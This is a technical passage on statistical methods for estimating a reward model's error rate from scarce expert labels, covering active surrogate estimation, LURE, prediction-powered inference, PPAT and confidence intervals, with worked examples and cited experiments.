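The main experiment of 2022 tested whether ASE works when the pool differs from the training data. Kossen and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on 2,000 MNIST digits after removing every seven. They estimated its cross-entropy on a pool of 60,000 digits that included sevens in their normal proportion. The network classified about 86% of the test digits correctly. The surrogates were networks of the same type, initially trained on the same data and updated at intervals with the new labels.

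Over 100 repetitions, ASE with XWED had a lower mean squared error than either uniform sampling or LURE with the expected-loss rule. LURE's error occasionally spiked when the procedure drew an ambiguous or mislabelled digit whose loss was much higher than its selection probability implied. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LURE, because with cross-entropy the root-mean-square rule can give it lower variance than the expected-loss rule.

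The choice of labels clearly affected ASE's performance, although ASE beat uniform sampling under every rule tested. Sampling by expected loss selected sevens almost exclusively. This helped at first, but the surrogate then stopped improving on the other digits. XWED concentrated on sevens early and moved on once the surrogate had learned how the classifier handled them. BALD reduced the error much more slowly at the start, then caught up.

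When the team sampled in proportion to the same scores, XWED or BALD, LURE's estimates had such high variance that they no longer beat uniform sampling. Pair 1 in the table shows why. Its label is equally likely to be A or B, and the reward model would incur a large loss if B won, so a weighted estimate needs to sample it often. But both scores are zero because the members agree, so proportional sampling would never select it. An item with a score just above zero would get a very large weight.

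Retraining the surrogate was essential in this experiment. When the team froze it after its initial training without sevens, neither ASE nor LURE beat uniform sampling at any budget.

### Accurate estimates with no test labels

A second set of experiments used a pool that resembled the training data. The team audited ResNet-18 classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet, a wider variant, on CIFAR-100. They trained each model on 40,000 images, estimated its cross-entropy from a pool of 2,000, and used another 20,000 to establish the true value. Ensembles of the same kinds of network served as surrogates. The team kept the surrogates fixed as labels came in, because 50 new labels made no noticeable difference to models trained on 40,000 images.

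When the surrogate is fixed, the ASE estimate is constant and uses no test labels. Across 1,000 random test sets, its median squared error was still far below that of LURE or uniform sampling with up to 50 labels. It was close to the error that would remain even after labelling the whole pool, because the pool is a finite sample of 2,000 images. Kossen and colleagues found the same advantage when they estimated accuracy instead of cross-entropy, and when they cut the training set to 10,000 images.

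These conditions are favourable because the surrogates had tens of thousands of correct labels from the same distribution as the pool, and the team calibrated the networks' probabilities on held-out images. A reward model's training data may be much less useful for predicting physicians' preferences. If lay users supplied the labels, a surrogate trained on them predicts lay preferences, which often differ from physicians'.

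### Where the error comes from

Kossen and colleagues measure ASE against the population risk r, not the pool risk. Let G(φ) be the average loss that a surrogate with parameters φ would predict over that population. Training produces the parameters Φ, while φ* are the parameters that bring G closest to r. The error is then at most the sum of three parts:

|R̂_ASE − r| ≤ |R̂_ASE − G(Φ)| + |G(φ*) − r| + |G(Φ) − G(φ*)|

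- The finite-pool error, |R̂_ASE − G(Φ)|, arises because the auditor averages predictions over N items instead of the whole population. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. It largely drops out when the target is the pool risk itself, as it is for the worked pool.
- The limited-surrogate error, |G(φ*) − r|, is what remains with the best parameters that this type of surrogate allows.
- The imperfect-training error, |G(Φ) − G(φ*)|, is the gap between the surrogate that training produced and the best one available.

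In the missing-sevens experiment, after one label, the finite-pool part was 0.00013% of the full error and the limited-surrogate part was 0.031%. Nearly all of the error came from training, which is unsurprising so early in the audit, when the surrogate had learned almost nothing about sevens.

The small limited-surrogate figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the definition of φ* requires only the average prediction to be right. In the worked pool, a surrogate that predicts 6.8% for every pair has no limited-surrogate error, but the auditor would have to know the answer to choose that number. Training fits the surrogate to the labels on the selected items. If the surrogate is too simple to fit the whole pool, the parameters it learns may give the wrong average however many labels the auditor collects. Kossen and colleagues show that ASE converges to the true risk if the surrogate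 converges to the true distribution of labels. Whether it does depends on the type of surrogate and on how the auditor selects its training data.

### Bias that more labels need not remove

A poor surrogate makes LURE's estimate imprecise without biasing it, but the surrogate's mistakes directly affect ASE's estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that ASE's average error stayed away from zero throughout their audits. On Keggdirected, a regression dataset about metabolic pathways, they used Bayesian linear regression as the surrogate and retrained it after every label. After 500 labels, ASE's median squared error was about 80 times that of uniform sampling. When they replaced the linear surrogate with a random forest, ASE beat uniform sampling and improved with more labels.

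The random forest made ASE substantially worse than uniform sampling on CIFAR-10. A Bayesian neural network gave about twice the median squared error of uniform sampling. Both image surrogates were fixed, so their bias could not shrink, while the error of uniform sampling kept falling over 500 labels. The 2022 experiments in which a fixed surrogate beat uniform sampling stopped at 50 labels. Fixed language-model surrogates also made ASE less reliable than LURE in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*.

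ASE does not provide a valid confidence interval either, unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the surrogate and the audited model. A fixed surrogate gives the same estimate every time on the same pool, so repeating the audit does not show how large its error is. The spread of predictions within an ensemble does not solve this, because it cannot reveal a mistake that all the members share. Kossen and colleagues call ASE estimates "inherently subjective" and advise monitoring decisions based on them more carefully.

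### A surrogate with the reward model's blind spot

The most serious failure in an expert audit occurs when the surrogate makes the same mistakes as the reward model. Suppose both learned from similar preference data, and every member of the surrogate ensemble gives a 10% chance of disagreement on the hard pairs in the worked pool, where the true rate is 50%. ASE then reports 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, less than half the true error rate of 6.8%. If the same surrogate is instead used to set the sampling probabilities under the square-root rule, a weighted estimate from 200 labels is still centred on the true rate. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, smaller than uniform sampling would give.

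New labels would correct ASE only if some of them came from the hard pairs. But the members all give 10% for those pairs, so XWED is zero and the rule selects other pairs for physicians to label. XWED worked in the missing-sevens experiment because the surrogate was uncertain about the unfamiliar digits, but it does not protect against a mistake that all the members make confidently.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate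 models, and among models that shared a developer or architecture. Neither paper compared a reward model with a surrogate, but both suggest that a strong model from another company is not necessarily an independent check.

Weaker models' errors may be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight ones. But the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time, so their raw predictions would badly overstate the error of a good reward model. An auditor would have to calibrate them on expert labels before using them in ASE.

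### When the trade is worth making

ASE replaces sampling variance with a bias of unknown size, so it is most attractive when the budget is very small. In the worked pool, a weighted estimate with the square-root rule has a standard error of about 4.2 points with 20 labels and 1.3 points with 200. ASE is more accurate up to about 90 labels if the surrogate's average prediction is off by a constant 2 points, and up to about 350 if it is off by 1 point. The experiments of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues fit this pattern. ASE sometimes had a lower error than their own unbiased method at very small budgets, but not at larger ones.

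But the auditor doesn't know the bias. Comparing the surrogate's predictions with expert labels on 50 uniformly sampled pairs would estimate it with a standard error of about 2.9 points in the worked example's pool, even for a well-calibrated surrogate. That is precise enough to reveal a large bias, but not one of 1 or 2 points. ASE therefore suits early checks during development, when a rough figure is enough and the surrogate has learned from expert labels on similar items. It is a poor basis for a published error rate or a decision to deploy a medical reward model.

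An auditor who wants to try ASE can check its estimate by drawing items at random, with a probability floor, and saving the probabilities. The same labels can then train the surrogate and support a weighted estimate, and a large gap between the two estimates suggests that the surrogate may be wrong. In the missing-sevens experiment, ASE still performed well when the team drew items at random in proportion to their XWED or BALD scores, though not quite as well as when the team always took the item with the highest XWED score. For the weighted estimate to be useful, however, the probabilities should follow the expected size of the loss, because drawing by XWED or BALD scores gave LURE its high variance.

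## Adding cheap judgements without adding bias

Averaging a surrogate's predictions gives an auditor no protection against the surrogate's mistakes. The auditor can instead average cheap judgements over the whole pool and use expert labels to measure how far off that average is. These cheap judgements, or proxy labels, are usually verdicts from a language model asked which of two answers is better. The verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticizes evaluations that treat them as the truth. The methods below stay unbiased however poor the verdicts are.

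### Correcting the judge's average

Let ℓ̃_i be the proxy loss on pair i, which is 1 if the judge disagrees with the reward model and 0 if not. The judge rates every pair, so the auditor knows the average proxy loss R̃ exactly. If physicians label M pairs drawn uniformly, the corrected estimate is

R̂ = R̃ + (1/M) × Σ_m (L_m − L̃_m)

where L̃_m is the proxy loss on the pair that comes up at draw m. The second part has an expected value of R − R̃, so the whole estimate has an expected value of R. With unequal probabilities, the auditor divides each difference by N q_m and the same cancellation occurs. The proxy loss serves as a control variate, like the sampling probabilities in He and Owen's correction. With uniform labels, the method is called prediction-powered inference.

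Suppose a judge gives these verdicts on the worked pool:

| Group | Judge's verdict on the reward model's choice | Pairs | Physician disagrees with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Disagrees | 300 | 100 |
| Easy | Agrees | 8,700 | 80 |
| Hard | Disagrees | 500 | 400 |
| Hard | Agrees | 500 | 100 |

The judge disagrees with the reward model on 800 pairs, so R̃ is 8%, which is 1.2 points too high. It raises 300 false alarms and misses 180 real disagreements, so it matches the physicians on 95.2% of pairs. A uniform sample of 200 labels contains, on average, 3.6 of the missed disagreements and 6 of the false alarms. The average correction is therefore (3.6 − 6)/200, or −1.2 points, which brings the average estimate to 6.8%.

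*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. When the judge has rated the entire pool, the formula reduces to

Var(R̂) = (1/M) × [judge's error rate − (R − R̃)²]

This gives a standard error of 1.55 points for 200 labels, compared with 1.78 without the judge.

A bad proxy makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the judge disagreed with the reward model on a random 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate would still average 6.8%, but its standard error would be 2.77 points. The auditor would need 484 labels with the judge to match the precision of 200 uniform labels without it. A constant error does not change the estimate. If the judge disagreed on every pair, R̃ would be 100% and every difference would be lower by 1, so the estimate would be the same as without the judge.

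### The reduction factor 1 − ρ²

The auditor can protect against a weak proxy by applying only part of the correction:

R̂(λ) = (1/M) × Σ_m [L_m − λ(L̃_m − R̃)]

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Its variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the true and proxy losses divided by the variance of the proxy loss. At that λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the two losses.

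In the worked pool, the covariance is 0.0446 and the variance of the proxy loss is 0.0736, so the best λ is 0.61. The correlation is 0.65 and 1 − ρ² is 0.57, so 115 labels with the judge give the same precision as 200 without it. With the full correction (λ = 1), the auditor would need 151. At the best λ, the fraction of labels saved equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of the labels, while one of 0.9 saves 81%.

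### Active statistical inference

Prediction-powered inference does not choose which items to label. As *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out, experts may therefore spend their time on items where the predictions are already accurate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined the correction with unequal selection. Their method selects items by independent coin flips, with probability π_i of heads for item i. Let ξ_i be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Applied to an audit, their estimator is

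R̂ = (1/N) × Σ_i [ℓ̃_i + (ℓ_i − ℓ̃_i) × ξ_i/π_i]

An unlabelled item contributes its proxy loss. A labelled item also contributes the proxy's error, scaled up to represent similar errors on items that nobody labelled. For a fixed pool, the variance is

Var(R̂) = (1/N²) × Σ_i (ℓ_i − ℓ̃_i)² × (1 − π_i)/π_i

Zrnic and Candès treat the pool as a sample from a larger population, so their formula has an extra term, the variance of a single loss divided by N. In both versions, the labelling rule affects the variance through the proxy's error rather than the loss itself, so the best rule is to label each item with probability proportional to the proxy's expected root-mean-square error on that item.

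The best rule changes which pairs the physicians see. In the worked pool, the judge is wrong on two thirds of the easy pairs where it disagrees with the reward model. With an average of 200 labels, the rule selects 10.7% of those easy disagreements, 5.9% of the hard pairs and 1.3% of the remaining easy pairs. The standard error is 1.06 points, compared with 1.53 when the auditor uses the same judge but gives every pair the same chance of being labelled.

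Zrnic and Candès identify their estimator as a form of augmented inverse probability weighting, a method for analysing data with missing outcomes. Its users often have to estimate the probability that an outcome is missing. The estimate is still valid in large samples if either the model of those probabilities or the model that predicts the outcomes is correct, a property called double robustness. In an audit, the auditor sets the probabilities, so the predictions can be wrong without biasing the estimate.

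The main experiments used 90% confidence intervals and measured how many labels active selection saved at equal interval width.

| Quantity estimated | Saving over labels alone | Saving over uniform labels with the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in Californian census data | about 80% | over 60% |
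| Association between two protein properties, with predictions based on AlphaFold | over 75% | 20–25% |

In the survey and protein tasks, most of the reduction in labels comes from the predictions, and a smaller part comes from choosing which items to label. The survey and census models were also trained on half of the available data, with all the answers known. An auditor of medical answers will rarely have that much expert data. In another test, the survey model started with only ten labelled responses, and active selection without retraining was less precise than uniform selection with the same model. With retraining after every 100 new responses, active selection needed about 30% fewer labels than uniform selection for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump.

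For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès's experiments departed from their paper's optimal rule. Let p be the model's probability for one of the two outcomes. If the proxy is the more likely outcome, its expected squared error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The optimal rule samples in proportion to the square root of this error, but the experiments sampled in proportion to the error itself. With calibrated probabilities, this gives the same variance as uniform selection, for the same reason that the expected-loss rule does. The experiments also mixed in uniform sampling, which can recover some of the optimal rule's gain.

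In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the sequential version on the election survey. Uniform selection gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mixture, and results on three other datasets were similar. The missing square root may have contributed to this result. Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a learning procedure for setting the selection probability converges to the highest value the budget allows. But the proof covers only rules that ignore the features of the current item, so it does not show that uniform selection is better than a well-chosen rule that uses them.

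### Prediction-powered active testing

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined the partial correction with LURE and call the method prediction-powered active testing, or PPAT. Its estimator is

R̂_PPAT = (1/M) × Σ_m v_m [L_m − λ(L̃_m − R̃)]

where v_m is the LURE weight. The quantity in brackets is the residual loss. Its average over the pool is R, because the values of ℓ̃_i − R̃ average zero. PPAT is therefore LURE applied to residual losses instead of raw ones, and it inherits LURE's unbiasedness for any fixed λ. The reduction factor is again 1 − ρ² at the best λ, but ρ is now the correlation between two weighted estimates over repeated audits: the LURE estimate of the loss and the LURE estimate of ℓ̃_i − R̃, whose true value is zero.

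The acquisition distribution also has to change. PPAT applies the root-mean-square rule to the residual loss, using a surrogate's predictions, and samples in proportion to

√E[(loss − λ(ℓ̃_i − R̃))²]

The expected squared difference between the loss and the proxy term is the variance of the loss under the surrogate plus the squared gap between the expected loss and the proxy term. An item gets a high score if the surrogate's prediction of the loss is uncertain or differs on average from the proxy term. The procedure also mixes in a small share of uniform sampling.

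In the worked pool with λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.11 for easy pairs where the judge agrees with the reward model and between 0.47 and 0.52 for the other three groups. The auditor is therefore more than four times as likely to draw a given pair from those three groups as a given easy pair where the two agree. Except where noted, the table assumes that the surrogate predicts the true disagreement rate in each of the four groups.

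| Method | Labels needed to match 200 uniform ones |
|---|---|
| Uniform draws, full correction | 151 |
| Uniform draws, best λ | 115 |
| Square-root rule using only easy and hard groups, no correction | 109 |
| PPAT, λ = 1 | 89 |
| Square-root rule using all four groups, no correction | 74 |
| PPAT, λ = 0.5 | 64 |
| Fixed number from each of the four groups, best allocation, no correction | 59 |

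Most of the gain comes from using the judge's verdicts to choose the pairs. Adding the correction reduces the number of labels needed from 74 to 64, but raises it to 89 if λ is too large. With λ = 1, the 9,020 pairs where both the judge and the physician agree with the reward model have a residual of 0.08 instead of zero, so their unequal weights add noise. Adding R̃ outside the weighted sum, as Zrnic and Candès do, would avoid this and reduce the number of labels from 89 to 73.

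### Choosing λ

One audit is not enough to find the best λ for PPAT, because the best value depends on how the weighted estimates vary over repeated audits. It also depends on the acquisition distribution, which depends on λ. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest fixing λ at 1 or 1/2. If the true and proxy losses vary by similar amounts, the best λ is close to ρ, and any λ between 0 and twice the best value reduces the variance. So if the acquisition distribution is held fixed, λ = 1 helps when ρ is above 1/2, and λ = 1/2 helps when ρ is above 1/4.

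They also propose estimating λ during the audit. The target is the value that makes the residual losses as small as possible in mean square over the pool:

λ† = Σ_i ℓ_i(ℓ̃_i − R̃) / Σ_i (ℓ̃_i − R̃)²

The auditor knows the denominator and estimates the numerator from the labels, using LURE's weights. With a probability floor, λ† also minimises an upper bound on the variance. λ† did as well as the best of eight fixed values on the two datasets where the team compared them. In the experiments, the team started λ at 0.5 and updated it only after every 100 labels, because updating it after each label can make the sampling unstable.

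Estimating λ from the audit's own labels introduces a bias. In the worked pool, a sample with too many pairs where the judge disagrees with the reward model tends to produce both a high λ and a large downward correction. A sample with too few such pairs tends to produce a low λ, which makes the upward correction too weak. With 200 uniformly sampled labels, the estimate would be about 0.3 points too low on average. The bias shrinks with more labels, but an auditor can avoid it by fixing λ in advance.

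### The PPAT experiments

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested PPAT with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repeated audits per dataset. Four datasets were tables of numbers. Two described metabolic pathways, one recorded hourly bicycle rentals and one contained readings from a smart home. The audited model was a Gaussian process, a flexible regression method, trained on 250 examples. The remaining 3,900 to 63,000 examples formed the pool. The surrogate was a Bayesian linear regression, retrained after every label. TabPFN-2.5, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, supplied the proxy labels.

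The other two datasets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, each with a pool of 10,000 images. The audited models were linear classifiers built on features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. A larger version of CLIP supplied the proxy labels without training on the task, and the surrogate was a fixed Bayesian neural network.

On all four tabular datasets, PPAT had a lower median squared error than uniform sampling, LURE and ASE for every choice of λ, although ASE sometimes did better with very few labels. PPAT also did best on both image datasets, except that with λ = 1 it only matched uniform sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. Residual losses vary less than raw losses, so PPAT is less affected by the poor surrogate that made plain LURE worse than uniform sampling on both image datasets.

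A separate comparison on one of the pathway datasets and CIFAR-10 included active statistical inference. The table gives median squared errors in units of 0.00001.

| Method | Metabolic pathways | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 41 | 130 |
| LURE | 1.4 | 250 |
| Active statistical inference | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| PPAT, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 17 |
| PPAT, λ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 10 |
| PPAT, estimated λ | 0.48 | 12 |

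PPAT did better than active statistical inference on the pathway data, possibly because it could choose from the whole remaining pool while active statistical inference processed items as a stream. The two methods performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, where active statistical inference set all its probabilities at once.

An ablation on four of the datasets tested the effects of the estimator and the selection rule separately. Uniform sampling with the proxy correction beat both uncorrected uniform sampling and LURE on all four, so a good proxy helped even without active selection. Full PPAT did better still, and it also beat both PPAT's selection rule with LURE's estimator and LURE's selection rule with the proxy correction. On the image data, some of its advantage over the second combination may come from using the root mean square instead of the expected loss.

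### Overlap between selection and correction

Once the proxy has guided the choice of items, correcting the estimate with the same proxy may add little. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. In their baseline, they sort items into ten bins by the judge's score, have people label the same fraction of each bin, and average the labels, weighting each bin by its size. On the preference data, sampling without the bins raised the mean squared error by 7 to 62%. The best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1 to 5% after binning, while a fitted correction reduced it by 5 to 38% without bins.

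The simple baseline was also hard for active methods to beat. With a budget of 250 labels, active statistical inference had a lower mean squared error than the baseline for only 7 of the 19 systems, and robust sampling for only 4. Robust sampling did beat a version of itself with uniform selection on 18 of the 19, so a comparison with uniform sampling alone would have made it look much more useful. An auditor should therefore compare any active method with a stratified sample that uses the same judge.

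### When the cheap rater has a price

The calculations so far treat the judge's verdicts as free. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) give each rater a price, c_g for the cheap one and c_h for the expensive one. The cheap rater scores T items, and the expensive rater labels each of those with some probability. The auditor chooses T and the probability to minimise the error for a fixed budget.

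Let V be the variance of the expensive rating and E the mean squared difference between the two ratings. If the probability is the same for every item, the best value is

p = √[(c_g/c_h) × E/(V − E)]

provided that E is less than V × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Otherwise, the expensive rater should label everything.

Suppose that in the worked pool a physician's label costs $100 and a judge's verdict costs 10 cents. V is 0.063 and E, the judge's error rate, is 0.048, so p is 5.6%. A budget of $20,000 then buys 196 physician labels and about 3,500 verdicts, which together give an estimate as precise as 255 physician labels would. Without the judge, the same budget buys 200 labels. The condition holds only if the judge is wrong on fewer than 6.3% of pairs. A judge that matched the physicians as often as the reward model does, on 93.2% of pairs, would be wrong on 6.8% and would not help with the full correction.

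That condition only determines whether physicians should skip some of the pairs that the judge has rated. For an audit that uses the judge to have lower variance than one that spends the whole budget on physicians, E must be less than V × ((c_h − c_g)/(c_h + c_g))². The two limits are almost the same when a verdict costs 10 cents. If a verdict cost $10, the first limit would be an error rate of 5.8% and the second 4.2%. The judge here would meet the first but not the second, and using it would give about 5% more variance than using physicians alone.

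When the judge's reliability varies, the best policy is to label item x with probability

π(x) = min(γ√u(x), 1)

where u(x) is the expected squared difference between the two ratings on that item, and γ depends on the prices and on how large the differences are. The expensive rater labels every item above a certain level of uncertainty. The advantage over a fixed rate grows with the variation in u(x), and disappears if the judge is equally reliable everywhere.

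Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the policies on comparisons of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of model answers. A small fine-tuned model was the cheap rater, and the majority of ten verdicts from a larger model stood in for the expensive one. The active policy, with settings taken from comparisons of other models, needed about 40% of the standard budget to reach a root mean squared error of 5 points. It needed about 50% when the dataset included only the pairs with the highest and lowest estimated uncertainty.

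A second dataset had human labels for whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document. The active policy was only slightly better than the best fixed rate there, because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little. A version given the true errors often did much better, so better uncertainty estimates could bring large savings. When settings from a related dataset were unavailable, the experiments started with 200 labelled examples to estimate them. That would use up the whole budget in the worked pool. An auditor with so few labels is better off using a fixed rate or settings from an earlier audit.

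### One judge in two roles

The same language model can serve as both surrogate and proxy. Its stated confidence determines which pairs physicians see, and its verdicts correct the estimate. This is convenient, but if the language model makes the same mistakes as the reward model, both uses fail on the same pairs.

Proxy loss measures disagreement between the judge and the reward model, so it is zero wherever both make the same mistake. A judge that always agreed with the reward model would match the physicians on 93.2% of pairs in the worked pool but add no information. Suppose instead that the judge gives the same verdicts as before on easy pairs, but on hard pairs catches only 50 of the 500 disagreements and raises no false alarms. R̃ is then 3.5%, about half the true rate. The corrected estimate from uniform labels is still unbiased, but its standard error with the full correction is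 1.90 points, compared with 1.78 without the judge. Even with the best λ, the judge reduces the number of labels needed by only 7%.

The damage is greater if the judge is also certain about those pairs, because their selection probabilities are then tiny. The correction does not help with the 100 overlooked errors from the earlier example. Their proxy loss is zero, so each residual is at least as large as the original loss, and drawing one still adds at least 50 points to the estimate.

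Liu and colleagues observed a milder version of this failure in one question-answering system. The judge gave answers in the top-scoring bin almost perfect scores, but humans accepted only 77% of them. Allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty cut the number of labels in that bin from 25 to 5 and made the mean squared error 71.7% higher than under proportional allocation. The team also altered the judges' confidence in 27 test configurations. Making the probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of them, and moving the probabilities closer to 50% reduced it in 20.

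The auditor can again reduce the risk by using a surrogate from a different model family and drawing some of the sample uniformly. It is hard to measure how useful the judge is within the audit, because 50 uniform labels from the pool in the worked example contain only three or four disagreements. Setting λ to 1/2 in advance is a reasonable compromise. With that setting and uniform draws, the auditor would need 117 labels with the original judge, only two more than with the best λ, and 187 with the judge that shares the reward model's blind spot.

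## How sure the estimate is: confidence intervals from a single audit

The standard errors given so far for the worked pool rely on knowing every physician's answer. A real auditor has only one sample of labels and must use it to work out how far off the estimate might be. The textbook formula assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. In active testing, each draw depends on the earlier ones, and the probabilities change as the pool shrinks and the surrogate learns. Statistical methods can handle both problems, but they can do much less about an item with a large weight that the auditor has not drawn.

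### Resampling the weighted losses

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* proposes a simple solution based on the bootstrap, a standard method that resamples the data to see how much a result varies. After K labels, the steps are:

1. Multiply each loss by its LURE weight.
2. Draw K of these products at random, with replacement, and average them.
3. Repeat step 2 many times (1,000 in the experiments).
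4. Calculate the variance of the averages.

Because LURE is unbiased, its variance equals its mean squared error, so step 4 estimates the audit's expected squared error. The square root of this estimate is an estimated standard error. As the number of repetitions grows, the estimate from step 4 approaches the variance of the K products divided by K, which the auditor can calculate without resampling.

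To test the method, the team ran 100 audits in each setting and used the spread of their results as the true mean squared error. They then put an interval of two estimated standard deviations around each bootstrap estimate, aiming for 95% coverage. In the paper's introduction, they report that the intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. In the results section, they report about 94% for a strong majority of runs with at least 100 labels. The second figure may be higher because it excludes small samples and the runs where the method failed.

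Both figures describe an interval for the mean squared error. They measure how well an auditor can estimate the size of the typical error, not how often an interval around the estimated risk contains the true risk.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that resampling treats the products as independent draws from one distribution, so the intervals have no theoretical guarantee. The bootstrap's proponents acknowledge this. Treating the products as independent also means that the bootstrap does not account for how much of the pool the experts have labelled. If they labelled all of it, LURE would equal the pool risk exactly, but the bootstrap would still give a nonzero standard error. In the worked pool, where 200 labels cover only 2% of the pairs, the bootstrap overstates the standard error by about 2%.

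### An interval based on the order of the draws

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' alternative uses the terms a_m from which LURE is built. Each a_m is unbiased whatever the earlier draws were, so the error of the estimate is a sum of deviations that each average zero given everything before them. The running total of such deviations is called a martingale. The deviations need not be independent for the martingale central limit theorem to apply. By that theorem, the total is approximately normal in large samples if no single deviation dominates and the sum of their conditional variances, suitably scaled, approaches a fixed value.

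The auditor can estimate the variance from the labels alone:

σ̂² = (1/M) × Σ_m c_m² (a_m − R̂)²

Here c_m are LURE's constants and R̂ is the LURE estimate. The interval is

R̂ ± z × σ̂/√M

with z = 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. The same formula gives intervals for prediction-powered active testing, with residual losses in place of raw ones. It remains valid in large samples if the auditor estimates λ from the labels.

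Like the proof that LURE converges, this one requires every unlabelled item to keep a selection probability of at least β/N, for some fixed β above zero. The losses must also not develop extreme tails as the pool grows, which they cannot do if every loss is 0 or 1. The hardest condition to guarantee is that the conditional variances stabilise. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues call this the one substantive assumption and support it only indirectly, through their coverage experiments. It is easier to justify when the selection rule does not adapt to the labels, which is a reason to keep the surrogate fixed if retraining would help little.

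### One interval by hand

Suppose an auditor draws five items from a pool of 20 and finds two errors. The first three columns of the table are invented, and the others follow from them.

| Draw m | Probability q_m | Loss L_m | a_m | c_m | c_m(a_m − R̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.88 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.16 |
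| 5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.25 | −0.18 |

On the third draw, for example, the auditor already knows of one error, which contributes 1/20 = 0.05. The new error contributes 1/(20 × 0.10) = 0.50, so a_3 is 0.55. The average of c_m × a_m is the LURE estimate, 0.243. The squares of the last column average 0.0434, so σ̂ is 0.208 and the standard error is 0.208/√5 = 0.093. The 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.43.

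Five labels are far too few for a normal approximation. The interval's lower limit is below 0.10, which is impossible because the auditor has already found two errors among the pool's 20 items. The bootstrap would give a standard error of 0.133, partly because it does not account for a quarter of the pool already being labelled.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also checked 90% intervals. After 500 labels, the intervals for prediction-powered active testing contained the true pool risk in 88 to 90% of audits on one of the metabolic-pathway datasets and in 89 to 90% on CIFAR-10. They were generally narrower than LURE's intervals, which contained it in 89% of audits on the pathway data but only 68% on CIFAR-10. Intervals from active statistical inference contained the true risk in 98 to 99% of audits. They were wider than necessary to cover the pool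 risk, probably because they also allow for variation between pools.

LURE's result on CIFAR-10 is what one would expect if much of the variance came from a few large weighted losses that are absent from many samples. In the version of the worked example where the surrogate misses 100 errors, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate in roughly 84% of audits with 200 labels, but in only about 30% with 2,000. The bootstrap would do no better, because it can only resample the outputs the auditor has already drawn.

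### Labels that arrive in batches

A panel of physicians usually works in sessions, so an auditor may prefer to choose a batch, study the labels and then choose the next batch. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) provides large-sample confidence intervals for this design. In each wave, items are selected independently of one another, with probabilities that may depend on all earlier labels. An item not selected in one wave can still be selected in a later one.

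With two waves, an item chosen in the first has weight 1/π₁, where π₁ is its probability of selection in that wave. An item chosen in the second has weight 1/((1 − π₁)π₂), where π₂ is its probability of selection in the second wave given that it wasn't chosen in the first. Each wave gives an unbiased estimate, and the auditor combines the two in proportions fixed beforehand. The method can use proxy labels to reduce the variance. Its intervals are for the population from which the pool was drawn, not for the pool itself, and they require selection probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1.

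### Intervals that allow early stopping

All the intervals above assume that the number of labels doesn't depend on the results. Suppose an auditor calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every 40 labels, up to 200. Even if the normal approximation is perfect, the chance that at least one of the five intervals misses the truth is about 14%. If the auditor stops at the first interval that gives the answer they want, the interval they report can have more than a 5% chance of missing the truth.

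A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The auditor can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and report the current interval. Early stopping can still bias the point estimate, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, constructed confidence sequences for auditors who check a company's transactions. The auditor wants to estimate what fraction of the total reported money is misstated, and to stop once the interval is narrow enough. Transactions are drawn without replacement, with probabilities that can change after every check. If all transactions have the same value, the misstated fraction has the same form as the pool risk.

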